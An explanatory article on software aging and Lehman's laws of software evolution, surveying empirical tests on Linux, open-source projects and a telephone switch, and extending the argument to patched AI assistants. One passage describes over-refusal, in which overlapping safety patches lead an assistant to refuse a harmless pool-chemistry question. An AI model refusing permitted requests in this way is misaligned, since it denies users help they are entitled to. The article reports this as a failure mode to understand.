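# Software aging, growing complexity and technical debt under continued maintenance

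## Maintenance, patches and the several meanings of software aging

Software aging is the decline of a program over years of use. The program suits its users less well, costs more to change, or runs worse than it once did. Programmers also speak of software rot and code decay, though they do not always mean the same thing by these terms. Aging matters economically because most of the money spent on a long-lived program is spent after its first release. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites typical estimates of 60 to 80 percent of total cost. Companies that run AI assistants now also release a system, watch for failures and correct them while people are using it, and some of the worry about AI safety concerns the effects of those corrections as they accumulate.

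Parnas (2007), in *Software Aging*, the text of a 1994 plenary talk, has an imagined computer scientist object that software cannot age because a program is a mathematical product, and mathematics does not decay. On this view, a program that is correct today will still be correct in 100 years, and one that is wrong then was already wrong when someone wrote it. Parnas replies that this is "true but not really relevant". The same instructions on the same input do always give the same output, but people constantly ask programmers to change programs at short notice to cover new cases, and nobody asks mathematicians to do that to theorems.

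Maintenance here means all the changes people make to a program after its first release, including repairs, adaptations and new features. The final draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), defines the term more broadly to include help desks, training and planning before release, but its categories of change are useful. Corrective maintenance repairs discovered problems. Preventive maintenance repairs latent faults before they cause trouble in live use. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change, such as after an operating system upgrade. Additive maintenance introduces new functions, while perfective maintenance improves qualities such as performance and ease of later change. Emergency maintenance is an unscheduled temporary fix that keeps a system running until a proper correction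 is ready.

Repairs are the smaller part of this work. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* gives the traditional textbook split as 50 percent perfective (which in that older scheme includes new functions), 25 percent adaptive, 21 percent corrective and 4 percent preventive. It says these figures come from studies from the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on software engineering, puts enhancement and adaptation together at over 80 percent.

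A patch is a narrower change that corrects one observed failure. The word was once literal, and Parnas recalls programmers mending programs on paper tape with glue and paper.

### A pricing function with four exceptions

Take an online shop that prices every order by one rule, quantity times list price. Over a few years its programmers add four exceptions, one below the other. Orders of 100 units or more get 10 percent off. Registered charities get 15 percent off. A coupon takes off $5. Finally, no order may cost less than $20, because the shop was losing money on small parcels. (Whether that last change is a correction or an enhancement depends on whether one thinks the shop always required orders to cover their handling, which is one reason to treat the percentages above with care.)

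Each exception is easy to understand alone, but it can be hard to tell how two of them combine. A charity that orders 200 units might get 25 percent off, 23.5 percent (one discount on top of the other), or only the larger discount. A charity with a coupon and a $100 order pays $80 if the coupon is applied last and $80.75 if it is applied first. A charity's $22 order falls to $18.70 after the discount, which is below the minimum. With n exceptions there are up to n(n−1)/2 pairs to consider, so four exceptions give up to six pairs, ten give up to 45 and twenty give up to 190. Some pairs never apply to the same order. If the shop issued no coupons to charities, for example, there would be one less pair to consider. Parnas describes the maintainer's burden as having to know both the original rule and its exceptions. The maintainer also has to find out what happens where the exceptions overlap.

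The usual measure of this kind of growth is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. If the code is drawn as a graph, with a node for each statement and an edge for each possible step from one statement to the next, the complexity is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus two. When every decision is yes-or-no, this equals the number of decisions plus one, so in practice nobody needs to draw the graph. The pricing function's complexity rises from 1 to 5. Complexity does not always rise with length. Watson and McCabe show one function with 282 lines and a complexity of 1, and another with 30 lines and a complexity of 28. They recommend limiting each function to a complexity of 10, or explaining in writing why it exceeds that limit.

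Each new exception adds one to the complexity number, but the number of pairs of exceptions grows faster, and testing can leave those pairs unchecked. Watson and McCabe's method requires as many tests as the complexity number. A tester can choose them by starting from an ordinary case and flipping one decision at a time. For the pricing function, that gives five tests, one for a plain order and one for each exception alone. These tests satisfy the criterion, but none combines two exceptions, although the four decisions allow 16 combinations. The method does catch errors that looser testing misses. In Watson and McCabe's example, a function should leave a number unchanged, but one decision wrongly adds 1 and a second wrongly subtracts 1. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, exercise every branch without revealing the error. A test with only one condition true exposes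 it.

Now a customer complains that she paid $20 for a $22 order despite using a $5 coupon. The coupon had brought the price down to $17, and the minimum raised it back to $20. The shop agrees that she should have received the full $5 off, so a programmer changes the code to apply the coupon after the minimum, and her order now costs $17. But a $6 order with a coupon now costs $15 ($20 minus $5), and the shop is losing money on small parcels again. Programmers call this a regression, meaning that a change breaks something that used to work. Regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change, would catch this one only if somebody had written a test for a small order with a coupon. Repeating every test on a large program is expensive, as the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* points out, so maintainers often rerun a selection.

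If each such repair introduces r new errors on average, clearing 100 errors takes 100/(1−r) repairs, or 125 if r is 0.2 and 200 if r is 0.5. If r is 1 or more, the errors are never all cleared. Parnas reports that observers in the early years of the industry documented cases where r was above 1, in which the failure rate rose with every attempt to lower it and the owners often had to abandon the product or at least stop repairing it.

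A programmer could still repair the pricing function by collecting the exceptions in one table, listed in the order in which they apply, and leave every price as it was. This is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does in order to make later changes easier. The next exception would become a new row, and whoever added it would at least see that it needed a place in the order. But Watson and McCabe observe that programmers correct and extend programs much more often by adding code than by deleting it, and under Lehman's second law of software evolution, as worded in the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, complexity increases unless someone works to contain it.

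### Four things that go by the name of aging

In the simplest case, software ages without any change to its code. Parnas built a program in 1960 that would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it because users now expect more. He counts this failure to keep up as one of two causes of aging, the other being the changes made to the software. The pricing function ages in this way when the shop starts to sell subscriptions. Evidence of this kind of aging would be a growing number of requests and complaints while the code, and its output for any given input, stay the same. Figures for the time programmers spend on adaptation also relate to this kind of aging, but they don't show whether the adaptation does any harm.

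Structural aging is the claim that past changes have damaged a program's structure, making the next change harder. The four exceptions are a small example. Plain growth can easily be mistaken for structural aging, because a program that does more contains more decisions, and a rising complexity count may reflect only that. Better evidence would be that changes of the same size, made by equally experienced people, take longer or cause more regressions in code with a longer history of changes.

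Technical debt consists of choices that save work now and make later changes harder. Suppose the programmer who wrote the charity discount had no time to build a proper customer record, so she typed the names of thirty charities into the code and left a comment promising to come back to it. The discount works, but adding a charity now requires a programmer. That extra work is the interest on the debt, and the work of building the record is the principal. Such debt can exist on the day of release, before any maintenance. To show that it exists, one needs an identifiable shortcut, an estimate of the work needed to repair it, and extra work traceable to it. If the list of charities never changes and nobody has to work around it, the interest is zero, even if the code is ugly.

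Runtime aging affects a running process and leaves the code unchanged. The shop's server might keep every price quotation in memory and never release the space. After three weeks the memory is nearly full and a price takes ten seconds to appear. Restarting the server clears the memory, but it fills again over the next three weeks. The evidence for runtime aging is that memory use or response time worsens with the hours since the last restart, whatever the age of the code, and that a restart removes the problem. Parnas calls this "kidney failure" rather than aging and considers it easier to cure. Researchers who study the problem nevertheless call it "software aging", so it is worth checking what an author measured before citing a result about aging software.

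One kind of aging can lead to another, as when a careless patch introduces a memory leak, but their remedies differ. A restart frees the memory and leaves the thirty charities in place, and refactoring does not enable the shop to sell subscriptions.

### Building an assistant, and where a patch can go

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is part trained model and part ordinary software, and developers can patch both. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network, often billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on ideal responses written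 by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal may track, for example, whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it.

Several reward signals act at once, and OpenAI stresses that their relative weighting shapes the model's eventual behavior. In the simplest arrangement, the total score is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ, where each r is the score from one signal and the weights add up to one. Adding a signal can therefore weaken unrelated ones. If a developer adds a fifth signal to four equally weighted ones and keeps all five equal, each old signal's share falls from 25 to 20 percent. The datasets, reward signals, weightings and order of steps make up the post-training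 recipe.

Ordinary software surrounds the trained model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Filters, which are often smaller models, check requests or answers and block some of them. The harness is the code that manages the model's context (the text it has to work with), tools, memory and settings.

If an AI assistant tells someone to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, the developer can add a sentence to the system prompt, add a rule to a filter, or change the harness so that the model has to consult a safety database first. These changes can take effect within hours, and the developer can delete them later. A slower fix is to add corrective examples to the fine-tuning data, or add or reweight a reward signal, and then train again. Training shifts weights that also affect other answers, so the developer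 can't remove this kind of patch from the finished model like a line of code. To undo it, the developer can drop the examples from the recipe and retrain, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

Such changes tend to arrive in batches. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each involved new post-training, and the company often tested many minor adjustments independently, then combined them into one model and evaluated that.

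### The argument from accumulating patches

The safety argument carries the pricing function over to a system of this kind. In outline:

1. Developers discover many of an assistant's failures one at a time, after release, and patch each one separately.
2. Patches overlap, in that a single request can fall under several of them.
3. The number of possible overlaps grows faster than the number of patches, and soon exceeds what anyone can test.
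4. Developers add patches more often than they remove them.
5. So, as patches accumulate, the system becomes harder to predict, and harder to repair without causing new failures.

Two patches may overlap, as when one makes the assistant refuse questions about mixing chemicals and another stops it from lecturing users about risk. If someone asks how much chlorine to add to a swimming pool, the assistant may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal, or it may answer but leave out the one warning the user needs. Testing each patch alone would not reveal which will happen. This matters for safety because many of the patches are themselves safeguards, and a developer who cannot predict how they combine does not know which dangerous requests will get through.

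The conclusion is about structural aging, so the evidence must be too. An assistant that does not know last month's election result is out of date, and one that becomes muddled late in a long conversation but recovers in a new one is more like the server with the full memory. Neither case supports the argument. Evidence that later patches cause more regressions than earlier patches of similar size would support it, as would old patches that nobody dares to remove.

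Two of the premises are less secure for trained models than for code. Premise 4 depends on what happens when a developer trains a new model, since that may discard many old patches at once, which few owners of an old program can do. Premise 2 treats each patch as a separate exception, but a model trained on many corrective examples may learn a general rule that covers them all. In the pricing function, the exceptions stay separate until a programmer writes such a rule.

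## How repeated change raises complexity: Lehman's laws and their tests

The pricing function is made up, but the claim that real programs also grow more complex as they are changed goes back more than fifty years, to Meir Lehman. In 1969 he did a study inside IBM on how the company could program more effectively. According to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), the study was confidential at first, attracted little attention at IBM and did not change how the company worked. Lehman had figures for each release of OS/360, an IBM operating system: its size in modules (the separate units that make up a program), how many modules programmers had added, removed or changed, the release date, the labor and machine time, and the cost. These figures looked random when plotted over time, but when he averaged them, some rose smoothly and others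 stayed constant or repeated a cycle. He began to think of the whole process as regulating itself through feedback.

### From three laws to eight

Lehman presented three laws in 1974, in his inaugural lecture as a professor at Imperial College London. A system in use keeps changing until it is cheaper to replace it, its entropy increases unless someone works against that, and its growth is statistically smooth even if it looks irregular from close up. In 1978 he added two more, a constant rate of activity in a large project and a limit on how much a program can safely grow between releases. He reworded some of these in 1980, and in 1996 he published a list of eight, which he never revised again:

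1. Continuing change: unless people keep adapting a program, it becomes less and less satisfactory to use.
2. Increasing complexity: as people change a program, it becomes more complex and harder to develop further, unless they work to prevent this.
3. Self-regulation: feedback regulates how the program evolves.
4. Conservation of organizational stability: the organization's rate of work on the program tends to stay constant.
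5. Conservation of familiarity: growth is limited by the need of developers and users to stay familiar with the program.
6. Continuing growth: developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.
7. Declining quality: quality appears to decline unless developers adapt the program rigorously to changes in its surroundings.
8. Feedback system: the feedback runs through many loops, levels and participants, such as managers, developers and users.

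The second law concerns structural aging. In 1974 Lehman called it the law of increasing entropy and stated that a system's entropy rises with time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". He chose the word "entropy" to suggest that changes bring disorder, though he wrote "complexity" in the rest of the lecture. The 1978 version of the law also uses "complexity", adds that it "reflects deteriorating structure", and applies to large programs under continuous change. The 1996 version applies to E-type systems, omits the mention of deteriorating structure, and adds that the system becomes more difficult to evolve. Every version keeps the exception for work that maintains or reduces complexity.

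Lehman's idea of complexity included the structure of the code itself, the dependencies between parts of the program, and how hard the code is to understand for someone who has its documentation. Herraiz and colleagues compare this idea to what engineers would now call the complexity of a system's architecture. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts decisions in the code, covers only the code's structure, and this matters for the tests below.

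### Programs that can be finished and programs that can't

At first Lehman restricted the laws to large programs, meaning those with many users and a development team big enough to need several levels of management. But there was no clear line between large and small, and two programs of similar size could behave differently. In 1980 he instead classified programs by the kind of problem they address.

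An S-type (specified) program has a fixed specification, and one can prove whether the program meets it. An example is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Once such a program is correct, it needs no further change, which is one reason some old programs with fixed specifications have stayed stable. A P-type (problem-solving) program addresses a problem that one can state exactly but can't solve exactly in practice. The rules of chess don't change, but no computer can search every possible game, so programmers can keep improving the approximations. An E-type (evolutionary) program, such as the shop's pricing function, models some part of human life. It has to change when that part of life changes, and putting it into use creates new demands.

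The laws cover only E-type programs. Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, explain that Lehman's group later redefined P-type programs as ones that implement a paradigm, a description of the world that people revise from time to time. These programs change in steps, when somebody revises the paradigm, without the constant pressure from users that is central to Lehman's theory.

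Real programs don't always fit a single type. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues studied glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux systems use. It could be called P-type because it mainly implements published standards. They treat it as E-type because those standards and the hardware it supports have changed so much, and because the developers of Linux were once unhappy enough with it to maintain their own version for several years. They conclude that some of the laws may not hold for glibc. A defender of the laws could answer that glibc was P-type all along, so a fair test requires settling a program's type before looking at the results.

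### Why rising complexity should slow growth

Murray Woodside built the first mathematical model of the laws in 1980, around a balance between two kinds of work. Progressive work adds features. Antiregressive work keeps the program well structured, documented and open to further change. (Refactoring is antiregressive work, and so is writing down why the charity discount comes before the coupon.)

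Suppose a team has 100 days of work for each release and spends 10 of them on antiregressive work, leaving 90 for features. As the program grows, it needs more antiregressive work. If the team raises that work to 40 days, it has 60 left for features, a third less than before. If the team keeps it at 10 days, each feature takes longer because the code is harder to work with. The program grows more slowly in both cases, assuming that the team's total effort stays the same, which Lehman proposed as a separate law.

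Władysław Turski turned this into a formula in 1996. If S is the number of modules in one release and E is a constant that stands for effort, then

S(next) = S + E/S²

If a program has 1,000 modules and E is 100 million, the next release adds 100 modules. At 2,000 modules a release adds 25, and at 4,000 it adds about 6, so each doubling in size cuts the growth per release to a quarter. The program takes 23 releases to grow from 1,000 modules to 2,000, and about 186 more to reach 4,000. In the long run, size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of releases. Dividing by the square of S makes sense if the work of adding a module depends on the number of possible connections among the existing ones, since the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of S, as it did for the exceptions in the pricing function. Herraiz and colleagues report that the model closely fitted data from several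 industrial projects.

Many researchers took accelerating growth as evidence against the second law, because growth must slow if complexity rises, each addition takes more work as a result, and total effort stays constant. Accelerating growth does mean that at least one of these assumptions is false, but complexity may still have risen. Effort may have increased because more people joined, or the additions may have been largely independent of one another, so nobody had to fit them into complex old code.

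### Tests that measured growth

In 1982, Lawrence published one of the earliest independent tests, a study of nine projects over three to nine years each. Later reviewers disagree about what he found. Herraiz and colleagues say he confirmed the laws of continuing change and increasing complexity, but not the other three that existed at the time. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, report that he found little support for any law except continuing change. They add that he attributed part of the difficulty to the lack of a precise definition of complexity, which may also explain why the reviewers disagree.

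In a 1988 doctoral thesis, Pirzada compared three branches of the Unix operating system: nine research versions from Bell Labs, the academic versions from Berkeley, and commercial versions that a support group at Bell produced between 1983 and 1986. All three kept growing, but growth slowed as the laws predict only in the commercial branch. The research branch grew rapidly, and the academic branch's growth accelerated. Pirzada concluded that commercial pressure makes a program's structure deteriorate. This is plausible, because a team with a deadline has the most reason to skip antiregressive work. However, the evidence is weak, because it covers only one commercial branch over about three years and the branches differed in many ways besides commercial pressure.

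The result that started the modern argument came from Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and change. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 versions of its kernel (the core of the system) released between 1994 and January 2000. They had expected growth to slow, all the more because volunteers scattered around the world were writing the code without much central planning. Instead it accelerated. With X as the number of days since version 1.0, the number of lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines, closely followed

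Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

On this curve, the kernel starts at about 90,000 lines and gains 252 lines a day. After 2,000 days, it has about 1.43 million lines and gains nearly 1,100 a day. It is then 16 times as large and growing more than four times as fast, whereas under Turski's formula a sixteenfold increase in size cuts growth to about 1/250 of its earlier rate. The comparison is rough because Turski counted modules per release rather than lines per day. Extra effort could reconcile the formula with this growth only if the effort put into Linux rose about 1,100-fold in five and a half years, which is hard to believe.

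Godfrey and Tu's breakdown of the code suggests a better explanation. More than 60 percent of it was drivers, which operate particular devices such as network cards and are largely independent of one another. Much of the rest was parallel versions of the code for different processors. In the pricing function, these would be exceptions that never apply to the same order. Someone who writes a driver for a new network card doesn't need to know about the other network cards, so the number of pairs that matter hardly rises. Linux is therefore strong evidence against the inverse-square formula as a general rule, but much weaker evidence on whether complexity rises in code whose parts do depend on one another.

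Koch looked at a far larger sample, 8,621 open-source projects on SourceForge. He fitted a growth curve to each and found that most grew at a steady or falling rate, in line with the laws, while about 40 percent accelerated. Those that accelerated were usually large and had many contributors, a few of whom did most of the work. Herraiz and colleagues argue that the majority is weak evidence for the laws, because two thirds of the projects had a single developer and many projects on SourceForge are abandoned. If a lone developer gives up after six months, the growth curve flattens and the regression classifies the project as obeying the laws, even though nobody was changing it. This seems right to me only if the same caution applies to the projects that accelerated. The large projects were also the most likely to gain developers, so their acceleration doesn't show that the work stayed easy.

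Neamtiu and colleagues tested Turski's curve on 705 releases of nine open-source programs, including the Bash command shell, the Samba file server and the SQLite database. In all nine, the number of modules correlated with the cube root of the release number. This is weak evidence for Turski's curve, because almost any series that keeps rising will correlate with a cube root. A stricter test is whether the growth rate falls over time as the slope of a cube root does. It did in two of the nine programs when size was measured in modules, and in one when size was measured in lines of code.

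### Lehman's objection to counting lines

Lehman and his colleagues called the Linux result an anomaly and questioned whether it was comparable to their own results. They had measured size in modules and time in releases, while Godfrey and Tu had used lines of code and calendar dates. Lehman had already complained in 1998 that lines of code lack "semantic integrity" as a measure of what a system does, since the number of lines written for a given function depends largely on the programmer's taste and habits.

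Herraiz and colleagues reply that Lehman never specified how to measure the laws, either when stating them or in anything else he published on the theory. He had used modules and releases because companies gave him only a few figures, with one data point per release. Several studies that Herraiz worked on, some covering thousands of programs, have since found the two measures of size comparable. Godfrey and Tu also found that lines and source files grew at roughly the same rate in Linux. They preferred to count lines because file sizes varied so much that counting files would have hidden part of the growth.

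The critics therefore have the stronger case on size. However, plotting growth against dates rather than releases can change the result. Suppose a program gains 1,000 lines with every release, and its developers go from four releases a year to twelve. Its growth rate triples when measured over time but stays constant when measured per release. Godfrey and Tu used dates because Linux had stable and experimental versions in parallel, so its releases didn't form a single sequence. A better test of whether each addition becomes harder would divide growth by the hours worked, but neither side had that data.

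### Tests that measured complexity

Growth is at best an indirect sign of complexity, which researchers can measure directly if they have the code. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson measured it in 810 versions of Linux from March 1994 to August 2008. The average cyclomatic complexity per function fell, which they attribute mainly to the addition of many small functions. The share of functions with a complexity above 10, the limit mentioned earlier, fell from 15 percent in version 1.0 to about 8 percent in recent versions.

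An average can fall in this way while the program becomes more complex. Suppose the shop's software has ten functions, each with a complexity of 6, for a total of 60. Programmers add ten small functions with a complexity of 2 each, and meanwhile new exceptions raise two of the old functions from 6 to 10. The total is now 88, but the average has dropped from 6 to 4.4, even though no function became simpler and two became more complex. The average is still useful, because putting new features into small functions of their own is often good design, but it doesn't show what happened to the old code.

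At the other end of the range, Linux got worse. It had 15 functions with a complexity of 50 or more in version 1.0, 100 in version 2.2 and 400 in version 2.6, though these were still fewer than 1 in 100 functions. Most were in code for particular devices and processors, and typically consisted of a long list of cases, one for each request the function might receive. The worst had reached a complexity of almost 600 when developers replaced its list with a table for looking up the right piece of code, which reduced its complexity to 6. The same repair would have helped the pricing function. Some of the drop may be an artifact, since cyclomatic complexity doesn't count the rows of a table, but adding a row is probably easier than finding the right place in a function with hundreds of branches.

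Neamtiu and colleagues applied five measures of complexity to their nine programs, and the results depended on the measure. Total cyclomatic complexity rose in all nine, as did total common coupling, which counts connections between modules that use the same global variables. When they divided these totals by the number of possible pairs of modules, cyclomatic complexity rose in three programs and coupling in one. The average number of calls per function rose in only two.

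The totals overstate support for the second law because they also rise when a program simply grows. Dividing by the number of possible module pairs understates it, because doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the possible pairs. A program's coupling could then triple and still count as a decline. An earlier study by the same group, covering seven programs and 653 releases, had confirmed the second law, but the larger study did not.

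In *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications*, Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou (2016) examined 30 web applications written in PHP. They divided cyclomatic complexity by lines of code and tested for a trend across releases. This ratio fell in 12 projects, including WordPress and Drupal, rose in 6 and showed no significant trend in the other 12. They concluded that the second law doesn't hold for these projects. Like the average per function, however, the ratio can fall when a program gains many simple lines, even if its difficult parts stay as they were or get worse. The sample also leans toward well-kept software, because the researchers chose the large projects after PHP developers had pointed to their importance and signs of their quality.

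Most tests on open-source programs have contradicted the law, but a few have supported it. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou mention a supporting test of two C++ projects. Neamtiu and colleagues mention one in which the database PostgreSQL showed signs of rising complexity over seven years, while the results for Linux were inconclusive. Herraiz and colleagues point out that even Lehman's own research project in the 1990s lacked the data to confirm the law.

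### What would refute the second law

None of these results settles whether the second law is correct. Under that law, complexity rises as people change a program unless they work to keep it simple. A program whose complexity stays flat is therefore a counterexample only if people did none of that work, or too little to explain the result.

One can put this as an equation. Let P be the hours of progressive work in a year and A the hours of antiregressive work, and suppose that

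change in complexity = aP − bA

where a is the complexity that an hour of progressive work adds and b is what an hour of antiregressive work removes. The second law amounts to the claim that a is greater than zero. If complexity is flat, then aP equals bA, and that can happen in two very different ways. Imagine two teams that each spend 1,000 hours a year on new features. One also spends 300 hours on restructuring, and the other spends none. If complexity stays flat in both programs, the first case fits the law and the second refutes it, but a researcher who plots only complexity will see the same flat line twice.

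Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou note that Lehman allowed for flat complexity where a team works to keep it from growing, and add that this seems to be the case in the projects they examined. They may well be right, but they didn't measure that work separately. If flat complexity is itself the evidence that someone worked to keep it flat, no program could count against the law.

Neamtiu and colleagues note that even with release notes and a log of every change, it is hard to identify the work that programmers meant as simplification. In earlier research they had found that programmers rarely take steps specifically to reduce complexity, and that when complexity falls, it is usually a by-product of a large redesign. If so, defenders of the law can't simply assume that a steady effort at simplification lies behind every flat curve. They could count the redesigns as antiregressive work, but Lehman's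 1974 wording requires "specific work", and a redesign that reduces complexity only as a by-product hardly qualifies. The 1996 wording requires only "work". If that includes any careful programming, such as putting a new feature in a small function, the law is close to being true by definition, because any failure of complexity to rise could be attributed to such work.

Lehman did little to close these gaps. Herraiz and colleagues found that he revised the laws to keep up with changes in how companies develop software, not in response to contrary findings. He and a colleague explicitly rejected amendments from others, including Pirzada's. Herraiz and colleagues also conclude that later changes are no more difficult than earlier ones, but their evidence does not establish this. Most of the studies they review measured size or complexity over time, and a project can grow quickly because its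 changes are easy or because many more people are making them.

A better test would label each change as progressive or antiregressive before measuring its effect on complexity, then compare periods with much antiregressive work to periods with little. It would also need to record how long changes of similar size take as the code ages, which is closer to what code decay researchers have tried to measure.

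## How changes that ignore the design erode a program's structure

Lehman's second law predicts that complexity rises as a program is changed, but it doesn't explain how a single change does the damage. Parnas proposed a mechanism in his 1994 talk, which named two causes of software aging. One is "lack of movement", the failure to keep a program up to date. The other is "ignorant surgery", harmful changes made by people who don't understand the design. Owners who keep a program up to date therefore risk damaging it.

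### What a maintainer needs to know

According to Parnas, a program's original designer usually had a simple concept in mind. In a large program, a maintainer who knows that concept can tell which sections a change must touch and what the rest of the program relies on them to do. A maintainer who doesn't know it may still find a place where the change works, but the new code will probably conflict with the concept and add another exception for later maintainers to learn.

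Suppose the designer of the shop's software meant the customer record to hold everything the shop knows about a customer. The programmer who typed thirty charities into the pricing code broke that rule, perhaps without knowing it existed. If the shop later wants to send charities a different invoice, the next programmer will find nothing about charities in the customer record and may well type in a second list.

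Parnas concludes that after many such changes, nobody understands the program. The original designers no longer do because it no longer follows their concept, and the later maintainers never did. Further changes then take longer and are more likely to introduce errors. Maintainers in a hurry also don't update the documentation, so it becomes less accurate with every change. Parnas argues from experience and gives no measurements.

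Parnas's first remedy is to design for likely changes. The designer estimates which kinds of change are most probable and confines the code each would affect to a small part of the program. Most programmers instead divide a program by the steps it performs. In the shop, that might mean one module to read the order, one to price it and one to print the invoice. All three would depend on how the shop represents money, so adding a second currency would mean changing all of them. If one module hides that decision from the others, only that module has to change. Parnas also wants documentation precise enough for a stranger to work from, preferably in mathematical notation, and he wants someone responsible for the product's long-term future to review every design. For programs already in bad shape, he recommends adding structure whenever someone has to change them anyway.

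Parnas still considers aging inevitable, because designing for change requires predicting the future. Eick, Graves and colleagues give an example in *Does Code Decay?* (2001). The designers of telephone switching systems assumed in many places that a subscriber's phone stays where it is, but later developers had to support mobile phones that move from one cell site to the next. Even someone who understood the original design perfectly would have had to violate it, so ignorance can't fully explain the damage. Parnas adds that documentation is never perfect and that reviewers also miss things. He therefore thinks his remedies can slow the damage but not eliminate it.

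### One forbidden call and its copies

One needs a description of a program's design to say that a change violates that design. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, describe a program's architecture as elements, form and rationale, which are roughly the program's parts, the ways the parts may relate, and the reasons for those choices. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), a study of how practitioners see the problem, defines architectural erosion as the divergence between the intended architecture and the implemented one.

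Suppose the shop's software has three layers, with the web pages at the top, the pricing rules in the middle and the database at the bottom. Each layer may call only the one directly below it, so that only the pricing layer depends on how the shop stores its prices.

A programmer wants the product page to show an item's list price. The pricing layer has no function that returns it, so she reads it straight from the database. The page shows the right price and passes every test. Cyclomatic complexity doesn't rise either, because the new line contains no decision. The next programmer who needs a list price copies that line, and a year later twelve pages contain it. Then the shop starts selling in a second currency and has to store its prices differently. Under the intended design, this would mean changing one file. Now somebody also has to find and change the twelve pages, eleven of which contain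 copies of the original line.

In *Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan developed a way to find such calls. They observe that the box-and-arrow sketches engineers use to discuss a program almost always describe the code inaccurately. In their method, an engineer draws such a sketch, and a tool extracts the actual calls from the source code. The engineer then assigns each source file to a box. For example, a line in the University of British Columbia's *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* assigns the gcc compiler's file loop.c to a box named "Optimization". A tool then compares the sketch with the calls.

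The comparison can give three results for each pair of boxes. A convergence is an arrow that matches calls in the code, a divergence is a call with no arrow in the sketch, and an absence is an arrow with no matching calls. An example in UBC's *RMTool* shows 29 expected calls between a compiler's parser and its syntax tree, and two unexpected calls between its code generator and its symbol table. It shows no calls from the code generator to a box named "Object", although the engineer had drawn an arrow there. In the shop, the tool would draw a divergence from the pages to the database and label it 12. The method also works on large programs. According to Software Practices Lab's *Reflexion Models*, a developer at Microsoft used it in an experimental reengineering of Excel.

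When the sketch and the code disagree, somebody who knows the rationale still has to decide which of them is wrong. The team can then write the rule as an automatic dependency check that rejects any change in which a web page calls the database. Such a check would have stopped the first forbidden call, but not the list of charities, which put knowledge in the wrong place without adding a call between layers.

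### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone switch

The thirteen edits suggest looking for erosion by counting the files each change touches, which does not require knowing the intended design. Eick and colleagues did this using the change history of a telephone switching system's software. The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it over fifteen years. They analyzed one subsystem of about 2,500 files in 100 modules, to which some 500 people had made about 27,000 recorded changes.

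The researchers call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Since nobody can observe how hard a change should be, they defined "code decay indices" calculated from the records. These include a module's size, the number of past changes to it, the average age of its lines, and the number of files that a change touches, called its span. They also built indices that predict faults and effort.

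Eick and colleagues got their clearest result from span, the number of files a change touches. The share of changes that touched more than one file fell during early development to less than 2 percent in 1989, then rose to more than 5 percent in 1996. It had more than doubled, although about 95 percent of changes still touched a single file. Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the subsystem's growth could explain part of the increase. A reorganization might also explain some of it. One of the organizations involved had switched from assigning each module to one developer to assigning each feature to one developer, who edited whatever modules the feature required. A feature's owner may record as one change what several module owners would have recorded separately.

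To see whether changes were also crossing module boundaries, the researchers mapped the modules, placing those that developers often changed together close to each other. At the end of 1988 the map had two distinct clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between the clusters, relative to the spread within them, was 6.4. It fell to 3.8 a year later and to 3.6 by 1996. Over 90 percent of the decline came in a single year, the same year that span was at its lowest. This looks more like one disruptive set of changes than slow erosion. However, each map includes all changes since the beginning, so the later maps would be slow to show any further decline.

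The evidence on effort is much thinner. The company recorded working hours only for whole features, such as call waiting, and the researchers had figures for 54 of them. In their model, the number of files touched adds

0.13 × [log(1 + files)]²

to the logarithm of the effort, with other factors held constant. If these are natural logarithms, going from one file to two raises effort by about 10 percent, and going from 10 files to 20 raises it by nearly 60 percent. The model explains 38 percent of the variation. It also implies that features with more individual edits took less effort, which the researchers find puzzling and trace to about five unusual features. Without that term, the model explains little more than half as much.

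Eick and colleagues found that changes came to touch more files and that features touching more files took more effort. The work plausibly became harder, but the effort model has no term for the date, so it doesn't test whether a change of a given size took longer in 1996 than in 1989. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) presents an algorithm, meant to get around the shortage of data, that identifies which factors made past changes harder.

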